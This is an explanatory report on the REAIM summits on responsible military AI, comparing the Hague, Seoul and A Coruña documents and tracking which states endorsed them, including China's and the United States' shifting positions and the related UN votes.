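# What the REAIM military-AI summits and the 2024 Seoul Blueprint for Action achieved

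## The summits and the other talks on military AI

REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of international summits on how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Kenya plans to host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. Each summit so far has ended with a document that states may endorse: the Call to Action in The Hague, the Blueprint for Action in Seoul and the Pathways to Action in A Coruña. A state that endorses one declares political support for it but takes on no legal duty.

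### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Military AI is any use of AI by armed forces. The UN term is "AI in the military domain". The *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026), the Spanish gazette's text of an agreement on staging the third summit, lists uses including operations, command, intelligence, surveillance, training, information management and logistics. Many of these are far from the battlefield, such as software that predicts when a truck's gearbox will fail.

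Autonomous weapons, a much narrower class, select and attack targets without further human action. UN texts call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. An example is a drone that a soldier sends towards an area, where it picks out a vehicle and strikes it without anyone confirming the choice.

Software that recommends targets to a human falls outside the talks on autonomous weapons, because no weapon chooses its own target, but REAIM covers it. Such a program might use drone video and intercepted calls to list people or buildings that resemble known targets. An intelligence officer reviews the list, a commander approves a strike and a pilot carries it out. But the officer may have only a minute for each entry and no way to check why the program produced it, in which case the human review is less thorough than the procedure suggests. In the Carnegie Council's *From Principles to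 Action* (2024), Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who led a panel at the Seoul summit, counts the use of these "decision-support systems" in targeting among the risks that have already become real.

### Why the Netherlands started a separate process

Wopke Hoekstra, then the Dutch foreign minister, announced the first summit at the UN General Assembly in September 2022. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022), the aim was an agenda that would eventually lead to international agreements. The Dutch government was worried about a loss of human control, the escalation of violence and confusion over who is responsible.

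Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under a UN-backed treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). *AI in the Military Domain*, a mid-2026 analysis in the online law and policy journal Just Security, explains that the Dutch hoped to carry the discussion beyond autonomous weapons, include people from outside government and give states a fresh push towards common norms. The push seemed necessary because the treaty talks were slow. Their experts had been meeting since 2016 and had agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019, but had not moved significantly closer to a ban, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (March 2023). On involving people from outside government, Minister Hoekstra told the closing session in The Hague that AI is "as public as it is commercial" (*Speech by Minister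 Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, 2023).

Some governments wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons and had reason to fear that a broad, voluntary conversation about "responsible" AI would draw attention away from it. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for such a treaty, called the commitments made in The Hague weak. A week after that summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a legally binding instrument. Rosen, however, reports an emerging consensus at the Seoul summit that policy debates had focused on autonomous weapons for too long.

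In Seoul, Korean firms exhibited and demonstrated military AI in the lobby of the summit hotel, partly to promote their products. Alexi Drew, a technology adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, complained that just outside the doors "companies are actively selling the very systems" that need regulation, while experts inside accepted that governance would take years. The complaint is fair, but there is also a fair case for including the firms, because the people who know best what the software does often work for the businesses that sell it.

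### From The Hague to Nairobi

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries ran the first summit on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. Some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The summit had a public track and a private one, as did later summits. Anyone could follow the roughly 25 panels that outside institutions organised, while representatives of 80 states, many of them ministers, met in private on the second day. Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, announced a Global Commission on military AI (GC REAIM), an expert body that reported in September 2025.

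The Seoul summit followed on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom co-hosted it, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025). About 2,000 people again attended, including government delegations from more than 90 countries. The programme had grown to three plenary panels and 47 breakout sessions alongside the ministerial roundtable, according to the ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

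The third summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, later than planned. In May 2025 the South Korean ministry was still giving its dates as 11 and 12 September of that year. Spain's foreign and defence ministries organised the summit, with the Netherlands and South Korea as partners. Spain had invited ministers from 160 countries, according to the *FAQS* of its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. More than 80 delegations came, some from international organisations, and more than 1,500 people registered, according to the ministry's *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026).

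In June 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced at a conference in Geneva that his country would host a fourth REAIM summit. Some observers had expected the A Coruña summit to be the last. Etyang (2026), in *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*, reports that Thigo promised a shift from policy discussion to practical implementation, with an emphasis on training and on preparing institutions. The summit will be the first REAIM summit in Africa. *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, published by Kenya's Ministry of Defence, gives the dates as 14 and 15 April 2027 and reports that Kenya has already held a preparatory event at the UN in New York with South Korea and the Netherlands.

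The summits are open to every state except Russia, which the organisers left out because of its invasion of Ukraine. Russian diplomats have since called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else.

### How a summit document comes about

The host government leads the work, most of which happens in the months before the summit. Under the Spanish agreement, the foreign ministry's tasks include settling the summit's content with partner countries, running regional consultations and preparatory meetings, and inviting foreign authorities. The Dutch prepared in much the same way, holding regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and then an expert workshop.

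Before the Seoul summit, South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations in partnership with Chile, Costa Rica, Kenya, Singapore and Türkiye. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, identified six points of convergence and five main points of divergence in the consultations. According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, officials from 12 countries, including China and India, joined the Asian round. Participants did not have to endorse the resulting Blueprint, and China later declined to do so.

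Ministers probably have little left to negotiate when they arrive. The Spanish ministry's *REAIM Summit 2026 Tentative program* set aside half an hour for the final statement, after lunch on the second day. In Seoul, the Blueprint was endorsed at a closing session directly after the ministerial roundtable.

A government that dislikes the text cannot block it but can decline to endorse it, as roughly 30 of the governments present in Seoul did. The list of endorsers also stays open after the summit. Spain's page of endorsers, the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), for example, gives the names "as of today".

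### Three other forums

The CCW, by contrast, bans or restricts particular types of weapon, and its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Any deal is therefore likely to rest on a low common denominator, as the Associated Press observed in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts, which dates from 2016, discusses autonomous weapons. Other states and campaigners may attend, but only the parties have a say in decisions. The group has been asked to draw up elements of an instrument on these weapons without settling in advance whether it would be legally binding, and in November 2026 the parties extended the talks by two years. According to Just Security, many major military states want to keep the subject in the CCW because the consensus rule means they cannot be outvoted.

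Every UN member has a vote in the General Assembly, and a simple majority is enough to pass a resolution of this kind, although such resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly took up military AI as a whole in 2024, in a resolution that asked the Secretary-General for a report. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the resulting 2025 report was the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. In December 2025 the Assembly called a round of informal talks in Geneva. The United States and Russia both voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations voting record.

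*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that those talks ran from 15 to 17 June 2026 and were the first such gathering on military AI under UN auspices. Most states there wanted a new UN process open to all members, and many had in mind an open-ended working group, a standard UN format of that kind. The United States did not attend, which shows that the General Assembly can start a process by majority vote over a great power's objection but cannot make that power take part. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the 2025 resolution, so the governments behind REAIM are also behind its possible successor at the UN. Just Security's mid-2026 analysis points to a tension between REAIM and the UN talks, and suggests that the sponsors would answer that REAIM reaches companies and researchers whom a UN process would not.

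The United States used the summit in The Hague to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that, like REAIM, deals with decision-support software as well as weapons. The first version had 12 guidelines, including legal reviews of new systems and senior officials' oversight of high-consequence uses such as weapons. These made it more specific than the Call to Action. Neither document mentioned the other.

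Support for the declaration grew quickly. The trade magazine Defense and Munitions reported 47 endorsing states in November 2023. By the following March there were 54, and the text had become a list of 10 measures, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) by the US law firm Akin Gump. At the plenary, the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The process stopped when the US administration changed in 2025, Just Security reports. It had depended on one government to run it, while REAIM has passed from host to host, which may be part of the reason REAIM lasted longer.

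### What the evidence can show

There are three kinds of evidence for what the summits achieved, and the wording of the documents is the easiest to check. Comparing the three texts shows what governments were prepared to say together and whether the texts grew more specific between 2023 and 2026, but it reveals little about what armies do. A defence ministry can endorse a sentence about human control without changing how it buys or uses software, and outsiders may never find out. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a growing gap between the international dialogue, which emphasises risks and constraints, and militaries' accelerating efforts to adopt AI.

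Lists of endorsers and UN voting records show which states publicly supported a text and which later changed their position, but not why. A government may decline to endorse a text because it considers it too demanding for its forces, or because it wants a treaty and considers the text too weak. The totals are also uncertain. Hoekstra spoke of more than 60 endorsements on the last day in The Hague, while Just Security counted 57 the month after. Voting for three days of talks in Geneva also commits a state to less than endorsing principles for its own armed forces does, so a large majority in the General Assembly is weak evidence of support for the summit documents.

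The summits' results can also be compared with those of the CCW talks over the same years. Many of the same governments took part in both, but a single government could block an outcome only in the CCW, so the comparison helps to show what a process gains when no participant can block it. The comparison is uneven because the CCW group has been working on an instrument that might bind its parties, and a voluntary statement is easier to finish. It also cannot establish what would have happened without REAIM, because the Netherlands and South Korea were pressing the same subject at the General Assembly from 2024 onwards.

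## What the three summit documents ask of states

None of the three documents is legally binding, and none makes anyone responsible for checking whether endorsers act on it. They differ mainly in precision. The Call to Action is so vague that almost nothing a defence ministry might do would clearly breach it, whereas several clauses of the Pathways to Action are definite enough that someone with access to the right files could recognise a breach. The Blueprint for Action covers many more subjects than the Call to Action but adds little to what states are expected to do.

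### The Call to Action

The Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 numbered paragraphs. The first 16 set out shared views, and seven of these open with "We recognise". Governments recognise, for example, that an army may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI before testing it enough. The other nine paragraphs contain the call itself, but their verbs ("invite", "encourage", "welcome" and "support") are hardly stronger. One invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles, but does not suggest what these should contain.

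Governments come closest to a promise about their armed forces when they say they "will work to ensure" human responsibility and accountability for decisions made with AI. That promise would be hard to break, because an officer who approves 300 of a program's suggested targets in an afternoon is still accountable on paper. Another paragraph rightly calls for human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacity, but it gives no procedure or limit.

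The Dutch government, as host, described the document as a way to put responsible use higher on the political agenda, a modest aim that did not require precise clauses.

### The Blueprint for Action

The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) groups its 20 paragraphs under three headings: the impact of AI on international peace and security, the implementation of responsible AI, and future governance. In the opening line, the endorsers "invite all stakeholders", from states to universities, to do what the 20 paragraphs set out, so even a paragraph that uses "must" is part of an invitation.

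The verb "commit" appears three times, as governments commit to hold further discussions on measures for responsible AI, to cooperate more on capacity-building, and to continue the dialogue. All three commitments concern how governments deal with one another, and an army could honour them without changing its software.

The language on international law is firm. Military AI "must" comply with it, including, "as applicable", the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. But states already had those duties, and "as applicable" leaves each government to decide which rules apply.

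The Blueprint covers human control more fully than the Call to Action does. Governments "acknowledge" a list of principles, among them that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that "appropriate human involvement" is necessary, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. One army might require an officer to confirm every strike, while another lets a commander activate a system for the whole night, and both could call their practice "appropriate". Another principle is that personnel should be able to "adequately" understand, explain and trace what a system produces. The qualifier softens a requirement that is demanding for software whose own developers often cannot explain a particular output.

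The Call to Action had recognised a need to assess risks. The Blueprint lists them: design flaws, biased data, misuse, arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict. It also singles out uses for particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and decision-support systems for combat. Including decision-support systems is useful because the talks on autonomous weapons leave such software out. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at the time that the move towards action included setting out what kind of risk assessments should be made, according to NDTV's *South Korea Summit Announces 'Blueprint' For Using AI In The Military*. But the Blueprint does not specify who should assess a system, at what stage, or what result should keep it out of service.

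Governments commit to discuss a long list of measures, including "rigorous testing and evaluation", so a state can meet this commitment by joining the discussions without testing any of its systems.

On weapons law, the Blueprint's endorsers "encourage the development of effective legal review procedures". This builds on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges the protocol's parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Manoj Harjani, who studies military technology at Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), explains in *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) why these reviews are difficult. Few countries have the capacity to conduct them, the protocol does not specify a method, and AI is a general-purpose technology that lawyers cannot examine on its own as they could a missile.

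In one paragraph, governments stress the need to stop AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, whether to states or to terrorist groups, and include a clause on human control over nuclear weapons. The next paragraph calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors", a term it does not define, without cutting anyone off from civilian AI.

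The Blueprint's section on future governance is its longest and least definite. It calls for open and inclusive discussion, help for developing countries to take part, and further talks between governments on managing data. It also calls for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic" approach and for existing forums to complement each other. The Blueprint does not set up a secretariat, request national reports or set a date for a review. Elsewhere it says that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and development.

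Joyce Lee of Reuters reported in *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* that the Seoul Blueprint had more practical guidelines than its predecessor. It does cover more subjects, but the duties it gives states are still slight.

### The Pathways to Action

By 2026 the endorsers were "convinced that the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles. The Pathways to Action, the 28-paragraph document REAIM adopted in A Coruña, is still phrased as an invitation, but it uses more verbs for actions an armed force would take.

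| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human responsibility | "will work to ensure" it | "acknowledge" that it cannot pass to machines | "ensure" that states and individuals remain accountable |
| Testing | "recognise" the danger of too little | "commit" to discuss measures such as testing protocols | "promote" it and "integrate" it in procurement |
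| Legal reviews of weapons | No clause | "encourage" the development of procedures | "conduct" them, in line with existing obligations |
| Audit trails | No clause | No clause | "maintain" them |
| Chains of command | No clause | No clause | "encourage" clear ones |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | No clause | "especially crucial" | No clause |
| Outside checks | None | None | None |

The Pathways to Action makes its greatest advance on testing and procurement. It says states should write testing requirements into their policies, doctrines and purchasing, and tie each system to the uses it has been tested for. If an army bought software tested on desert footage and then used it to find vehicles in a forest, it would breach nothing in the Blueprint but would plainly depart from the Pathways to Action, and the contract and test records would show it. States still have some room for evasion,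 because the document calls for certification only "where appropriate" and says the requirements should be proportionate to a system's benefits and risks.

The text covers chains of command for the first time, but with a weaker verb, as states "encourage" clear lines of command so that individuals answer for operations involving AI. They also "consider" aids such as digital forensics and after-action reviews. The text is firmer on training, which should include a period of familiarisation before operational use. Under another new clause, decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement. The clause also lists fatigue among the factors that affect how much human involvement is enough.

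The national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", is the easiest item for an outsider to verify, because a ministry either has one or does not. But here too, the text only encourages states to appoint one.

The document's nearest equivalent to verification is a set of confidence-building measures, which states would take "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". States could share their policies and methods of legal review, visit one another's facilities or arrange crisis communications. The document also includes incident reporting but does not mention reporting to anyone outside the state concerned.

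### The Global Commission's recommendations

The Global Commission published its expert report, *Responsible by Design* (2025), five months before the A Coruña summit, in time for the Pathways to Action to draw on it. The Dutch had launched the commission in The Hague, and it had 18 members including its chair, the former South Korean foreign minister Byung-se Yun. The report's title refers to building legal and ethical compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development instead of adding it afterwards.

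The commission put forward three principles. Military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. Its design, development and testing must follow a structured process that leaves ultimate responsibility for critical decisions with human operators. And the people involved need training and institutional support so that they can make informed decisions. Five recommendations follow from these:

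1. Anchor military AI in ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, based on training and rigorous testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society, for which a yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point.
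5. Create a centralised network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu found in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) that the Pathways to Action broadly reflected the report's three principles but took up only two of its five recommendations, those on law and ethics and on national policies. The Pathways left out the binding nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network. Harjani and Liu were not surprised that the last two were omitted, because new multilateral bodies cost money to sustain.

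The count is slightly strict, because the Pathways to Action favours regional centres of excellence, "knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contacts, which would do some of the expert network's work without a central body. Overall, governments accepted the advice they could carry out at home at their own pace, and left out what would have tied them to a treaty or a standing institution.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

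The Blueprint's nuclear clause describes human control as "especially crucial" for all actions that matter to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch order to the work that comes before it, such as searching satellite data for signs of an attack. The clause would therefore cover an early-warning program that wrongly reported incoming missiles to a president with a few minutes to decide, even though a human would still give the order.

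Western nuclear powers had little difficulty with this. France and the United Kingdom had a long-standing policy in almost identical words, which the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes in its preamble. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reports that Tarun Chhabra, a White House official, had described keeping autonomous systems away from launch decisions as long-stated US policy. For China, this would have been a new commitment, and the White House had disclosed that Beijing refused to make it. China did not endorse the Blueprint.

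On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the Blueprint's clause because it covers only the decision, not the information behind it. They signed no formal agreement, but China had now publicly accepted the clause's central point. It is hard to say whether the summit helped, because the United States had been pressing China on the subject beforehand.

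The Global Commission then asked for a legally binding commitment, but its report is not quite consistent about this. The explanation under the recommendation allows for "either national policy declarations or an international agreement", and policy declarations are not ordinarily binding.

On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, the source of the preamble quoted above. The resolution "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines to that effect and to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they apply them. These disclosures would provide a modest check, and none of the summit documents has an equivalent.

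The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Maÿlis Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS describe the reasons the states gave. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, and China's reasoning was similar. Russia considered the debate premature until the nuclear powers had discussed the subject among themselves. Pakistan wanted the resolution to cover a wider range of risks.

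France and the United Kingdom had therefore rejected a resolution that quotes their own policy. These positions can be consistent, because a government can accept human control in general and still refuse to let others define it. The resolution also goes beyond their policy, which concerns actions critical to a decision, by covering whole systems and asking for published doctrine.

The Pathways to Action, issued two months after that vote, has no nuclear clause. Harjani and Liu of RSIS attribute this to nuclear-armed states' unwillingness to accept conditions on their arsenals, and the vote fits that explanation. But it cannot fully explain the omission, since the United States had endorsed such a clause in Seoul. Either governments' positions or the hosts' view of what states would accept had changed since 2024, and the texts do not show which. The omission does not cancel the earlier clause,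 because the Pathways to Action explicitly builds on the Blueprint.

Support for this promise has since continued outside REAIM. At the UN talks in Geneva in June 2026, many participants insisted that humans, not machines, must decide on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over them on 4 December 2026, at a conference that the nuclear powers did not attend. The states still pressing hardest for the commitment have no nuclear weapons themselves.

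### The argument over weak commitments

The documents drew criticism from the start. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called the first document "modest" and reported complaints from human rights experts and academics that it was not binding and did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones. A week later, nine organisations asked the Dutch government for a moratorium on developing military AI, according to ECNL's *Open letter* (2023).

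Critics also complain that the documents repeat what states have already accepted. South Korean officials partly conceded this in 2024, telling Reuters that the Blueprint covered much of the same ground as other principles, including the US-led Political Declaration. The paragraphs on international law and legal reviews largely restate existing duties. The provisions on audit trails and testing for defined uses in the Pathways to Action go further, so the complaint applies more strongly to the Blueprint.

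In his 2025 commentary, Harjani made the more practical criticism that the Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no institution and no money. He thought the document could not advance the governance of military AI without resources. He proposed working groups, each led by one of the Seoul summit's five host governments, and financial contributions from endorsers to extend the Global Commission's work.

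Harjani also defends non-binding texts. A treaty may be a long way off or never come, and repeated agreement on principles can meanwhile create norms that deter bad behaviour. Diplomats do not have to renegotiate terms they have already settled, and the documents offer some evidence that such shared terms build up over time. The Pathways to Action took up "responsible by design" from the commission's report within five months, and it repeats the Blueprint's point that machines cannot bear responsibility.

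A voluntary text can also attract states that would refuse a treaty. The United States endorsed the Blueprint in 2024 but voted against the General Assembly's general resolution on military AI a year later, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to Klare (2025) in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government with that view would be very unlikely to accept a binding treaty. But the United States did not endorse the Pathways to Action either, so asking little of states does not guarantee their support.

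In the nuclear vote, four of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty opposed a resolution that could not bind them. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS also argue that this opposition suggests the four expected the resolution to shape how others would judge their conduct. This is plausible, but voting against a non-binding text, like voting for one, has few consequences for a state, and the stated objections concerned the resolution's content.

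The documents' wording cannot show whether they affect armed forces, as nuclear command illustrates. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse vast streams of data. Analysts there may check every important output against the raw data, or they may see only what the software has selected. The Blueprint's clause on "informing" nuclear decisions was written for this kind of work, but it does not define human control or give outsiders the right to inspect how the work is done.

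## Which states endorsed the documents and which refused

China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action but not the Blueprint for Action or the Pathways to Action. The United States endorsed the first two documents but not the Pathways to Action, which is the most specific of the three and has the fewest endorsers. At the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea have won slightly more votes each year for resolutions on the same subject.

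### The counts

| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States attending | 80 | 96 | 80 or 85 |
| States endorsing | 57 (March 2023) | 61 (10 September 2024) | 35 (5 February 2026); 45 (July 2026) |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Russia | No invitation | No invitation | No invitation |
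| India | No endorsement reported | Attended, did not endorse | Not on Spain's list |
| Israel | No endorsement reported | Attended, did not endorse | Not on Spain's list |

Just Security's count of 57 endorsing states for The Hague may leave out the host, the Netherlands. In a later submission to the UN, the Netherlands referred to itself "and 57 other countries", a total of 58.

For Seoul, Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) gives the South Korean Foreign Ministry's figures of 61 endorsers and 1,952 participants from 96 countries. By that count, 35 countries did not endorse, but Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* reports that roughly 30 governments attended without endorsing. The counts may differ because some of the 96 countries sent only academics or company staff.

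Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that 85 countries attended the A Coruña summit, while Ermert's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 80. Both give 35 endorsers. Ten more governments had joined by July, bringing the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to 45. The fairest comparison is between Seoul's 61 endorsers and A Coruña's 35, because both were counted on closing day, but the later endorsements show that some of the missing governments were only slow to sign.

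About two-thirds of the 45 are European. Four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama).

Dawn's report also wrongly describes the endorsers at both earlier summits as around 60 nations "excluding China", which hides China's change of position. China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague, as Lee reported for Reuters in 2024 and DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) confirms.

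### China's refusal in Seoul

China sent a government delegation to Seoul and took part in the ministerial roundtable. Its representatives stressed there that China had already launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). This hardly explains China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint, since the statement described China's own record and didn't object to anything in the document.

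Any further explanation of China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint is inference. The foundation reports that observers suspect Beijing wanted nothing to slow its military AI when US restrictions on advanced chips were already holding it back. It also suggests that China prefers UN-led frameworks to agreements it sees as dominated by the West. A third possible explanation is the Blueprint's clause on human control over nuclear weapons, since China had earlier been reluctant to make a nuclear commitment.

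Military competition by itself is a weak explanation for why China did not endorse the Blueprint. China endorsed the Call to Action four months after the United States imposed its first sweeping chip restrictions in October 2022. The Blueprint was also too loosely worded to stop any Chinese programme.

The nuclear clause fits the timing of China's refusal better, because the Call to Action, which China endorsed, did not have one. China also abstained in 2025 on the General Assembly's resolution about AI in nuclear command. But the Pathways to Action left the clause out, and China still did not endorse it.

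China's actions since the Seoul summit are consistent with a preference for the UN. Just Security reports that China voted for the 2025 resolution on military AI, attended the talks in Geneva that followed and supported a new UN process there. But that preference doesn't explain why China endorsed the 2023 document from The Hague, since that summit wasn't a UN event either. China may have changed its position because it launched its own initiative eight months after The Hague and then had a framework of its own to promote.

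The Blueprint's clause on keeping harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors" may also have contributed to China's refusal to endorse it. Two months after Seoul, China's representative complained at the UN that export controls were cutting developing countries off from advanced technology. China could easily have read the clause as a defence of such controls, though this is conjecture.

China most likely did not endorse the Blueprint because it preferred to work through the UN and somewhat disliked the document's content. It might not accept strict rules from the UN either. According to Just Security, China is likely to be cautious about anything that constrains its military advantages, and so far the UN has only asked it to take part in talks.

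### The change in US policy

In 2024 the United States endorsed the Blueprint and then helped bring the subject of military AI to the UN. The draft of the General Assembly resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) lists the United States among its 22 sponsors. A year later, under a new administration, the country voted against the follow-up resolution.

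The US delegate explained the vote on 6 November 2025, in a session recorded in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said the Trump administration would reject any attempt by the UN "to assert control over AI" and did not consider international human rights law relevant to the subject. The position on human rights law was a change from 14 months earlier, when the United States endorsed the Blueprint, which names that law among the rules that apply to military AI, "as applicable".

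This explanation does not account for A Coruña, however. In the same speech, the delegate welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", which fairly describes REAIM, yet three months later the United States declined to endorse the Pathways to Action. Just Security notes that Washington has become less supportive of REAIM but has not rejected it in the way it rejects a UN role.

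Several people at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. They were describing governments in general, so their remarks are only indirect evidence of Washington's reasons. A wider reluctance to accept international commitments on AI seems a more likely reason than that tension, because the administration also suspended the Political Declaration, a non-binding text that Washington itself had written outside the UN. Klare connects the vote at the UN with President Trump's talk of a race for "global dominance" in AI.

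### Russia, India and Israel

The organisers never invited Russia, so its absence from the lists is not a refusal, though it would probably have declined. At the UN in November 2025, its delegate attacked the idea of "responsible use" as "an exclusively Western approach" and said it was based on criteria unknown to humanitarian law. The delegate also argued that other states were exaggerating the risks and that AI in weapons could make errors less likely.

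At the June 2026 talks, Russian diplomats called REAIM "destructive" but said Russia could accept a dialogue on military AI that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus but had met only informally that year because of US objections. Just Security suggests Russia may have made that choice partly in bad faith.

Excluding Russia therefore probably didn't lose REAIM an endorsement, but it gave Russia a reasonable complaint about procedure. Mexico, which voted for the UN resolution, made a milder version of the same complaint. Its delegate objected to the resolution's recognition of talks "between small groups of like minded countries" and to the repeated use of "responsible" before UN members had agreed on what it meant.

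India attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. It voted for the 2025 resolution but abstained on two paragraphs that referred to human rights law. Its delegate said that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India accepts no human rights obligations in that context, including for AI. The Blueprint's reference to human rights law may therefore be why India did not endorse it, although the qualifier "as applicable" would have allowed India to endorse it with a reservation. Pakistan, India's nuclear-armed rival, endorsed both the Blueprint and the Pathways to Action.

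Israel's choices are harder to explain, since alignment with the United States can account for only some of them. Israel joined the United States in voting against the 2025 resolution, after neither opposing nor abstaining on the previous year's resolution. But in Seoul it declined to endorse the Blueprint, which the United States endorsed.

### Votes at the United Nations

UN votes are a useful second measure because every member state can take part, including those that would not attend a summit. The totals below are from the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and votes on resolutions before the full Assembly does.

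In Seoul, Kenya's defence minister announced that Kenya would join the Netherlands and South Korea in leading the first UN resolution on responsible military AI. The UN General Assembly's First Committee approved it on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Russia and North Korea voted against, while Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia and Syria abstained. The Assembly then adopted the text as resolution 79/239. It asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on matters other than autonomous weapons, the same area REAIM had set out to cover.

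Klare reports that the committee passed the next resolution on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against it. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/58, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The resolution's main addition was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000, not counting staff. The Dutch delegate described this as a "step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint.

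The committee also voted separately on some paragraphs, including the preamble paragraph that Russia and Mexico both criticised for favouring small-group meetings. Russia named the REAIM summit first among those meetings. The paragraph passed by 146 to 0, with 10 abstentions. These figures may be slightly off, because they come from an automatic transcript that gives 163 votes for the whole resolution instead of 166. Even so, very few governments objected to REAIM strongly enough to register it in the vote, although far fewer than 146 have endorsed any of its documents.

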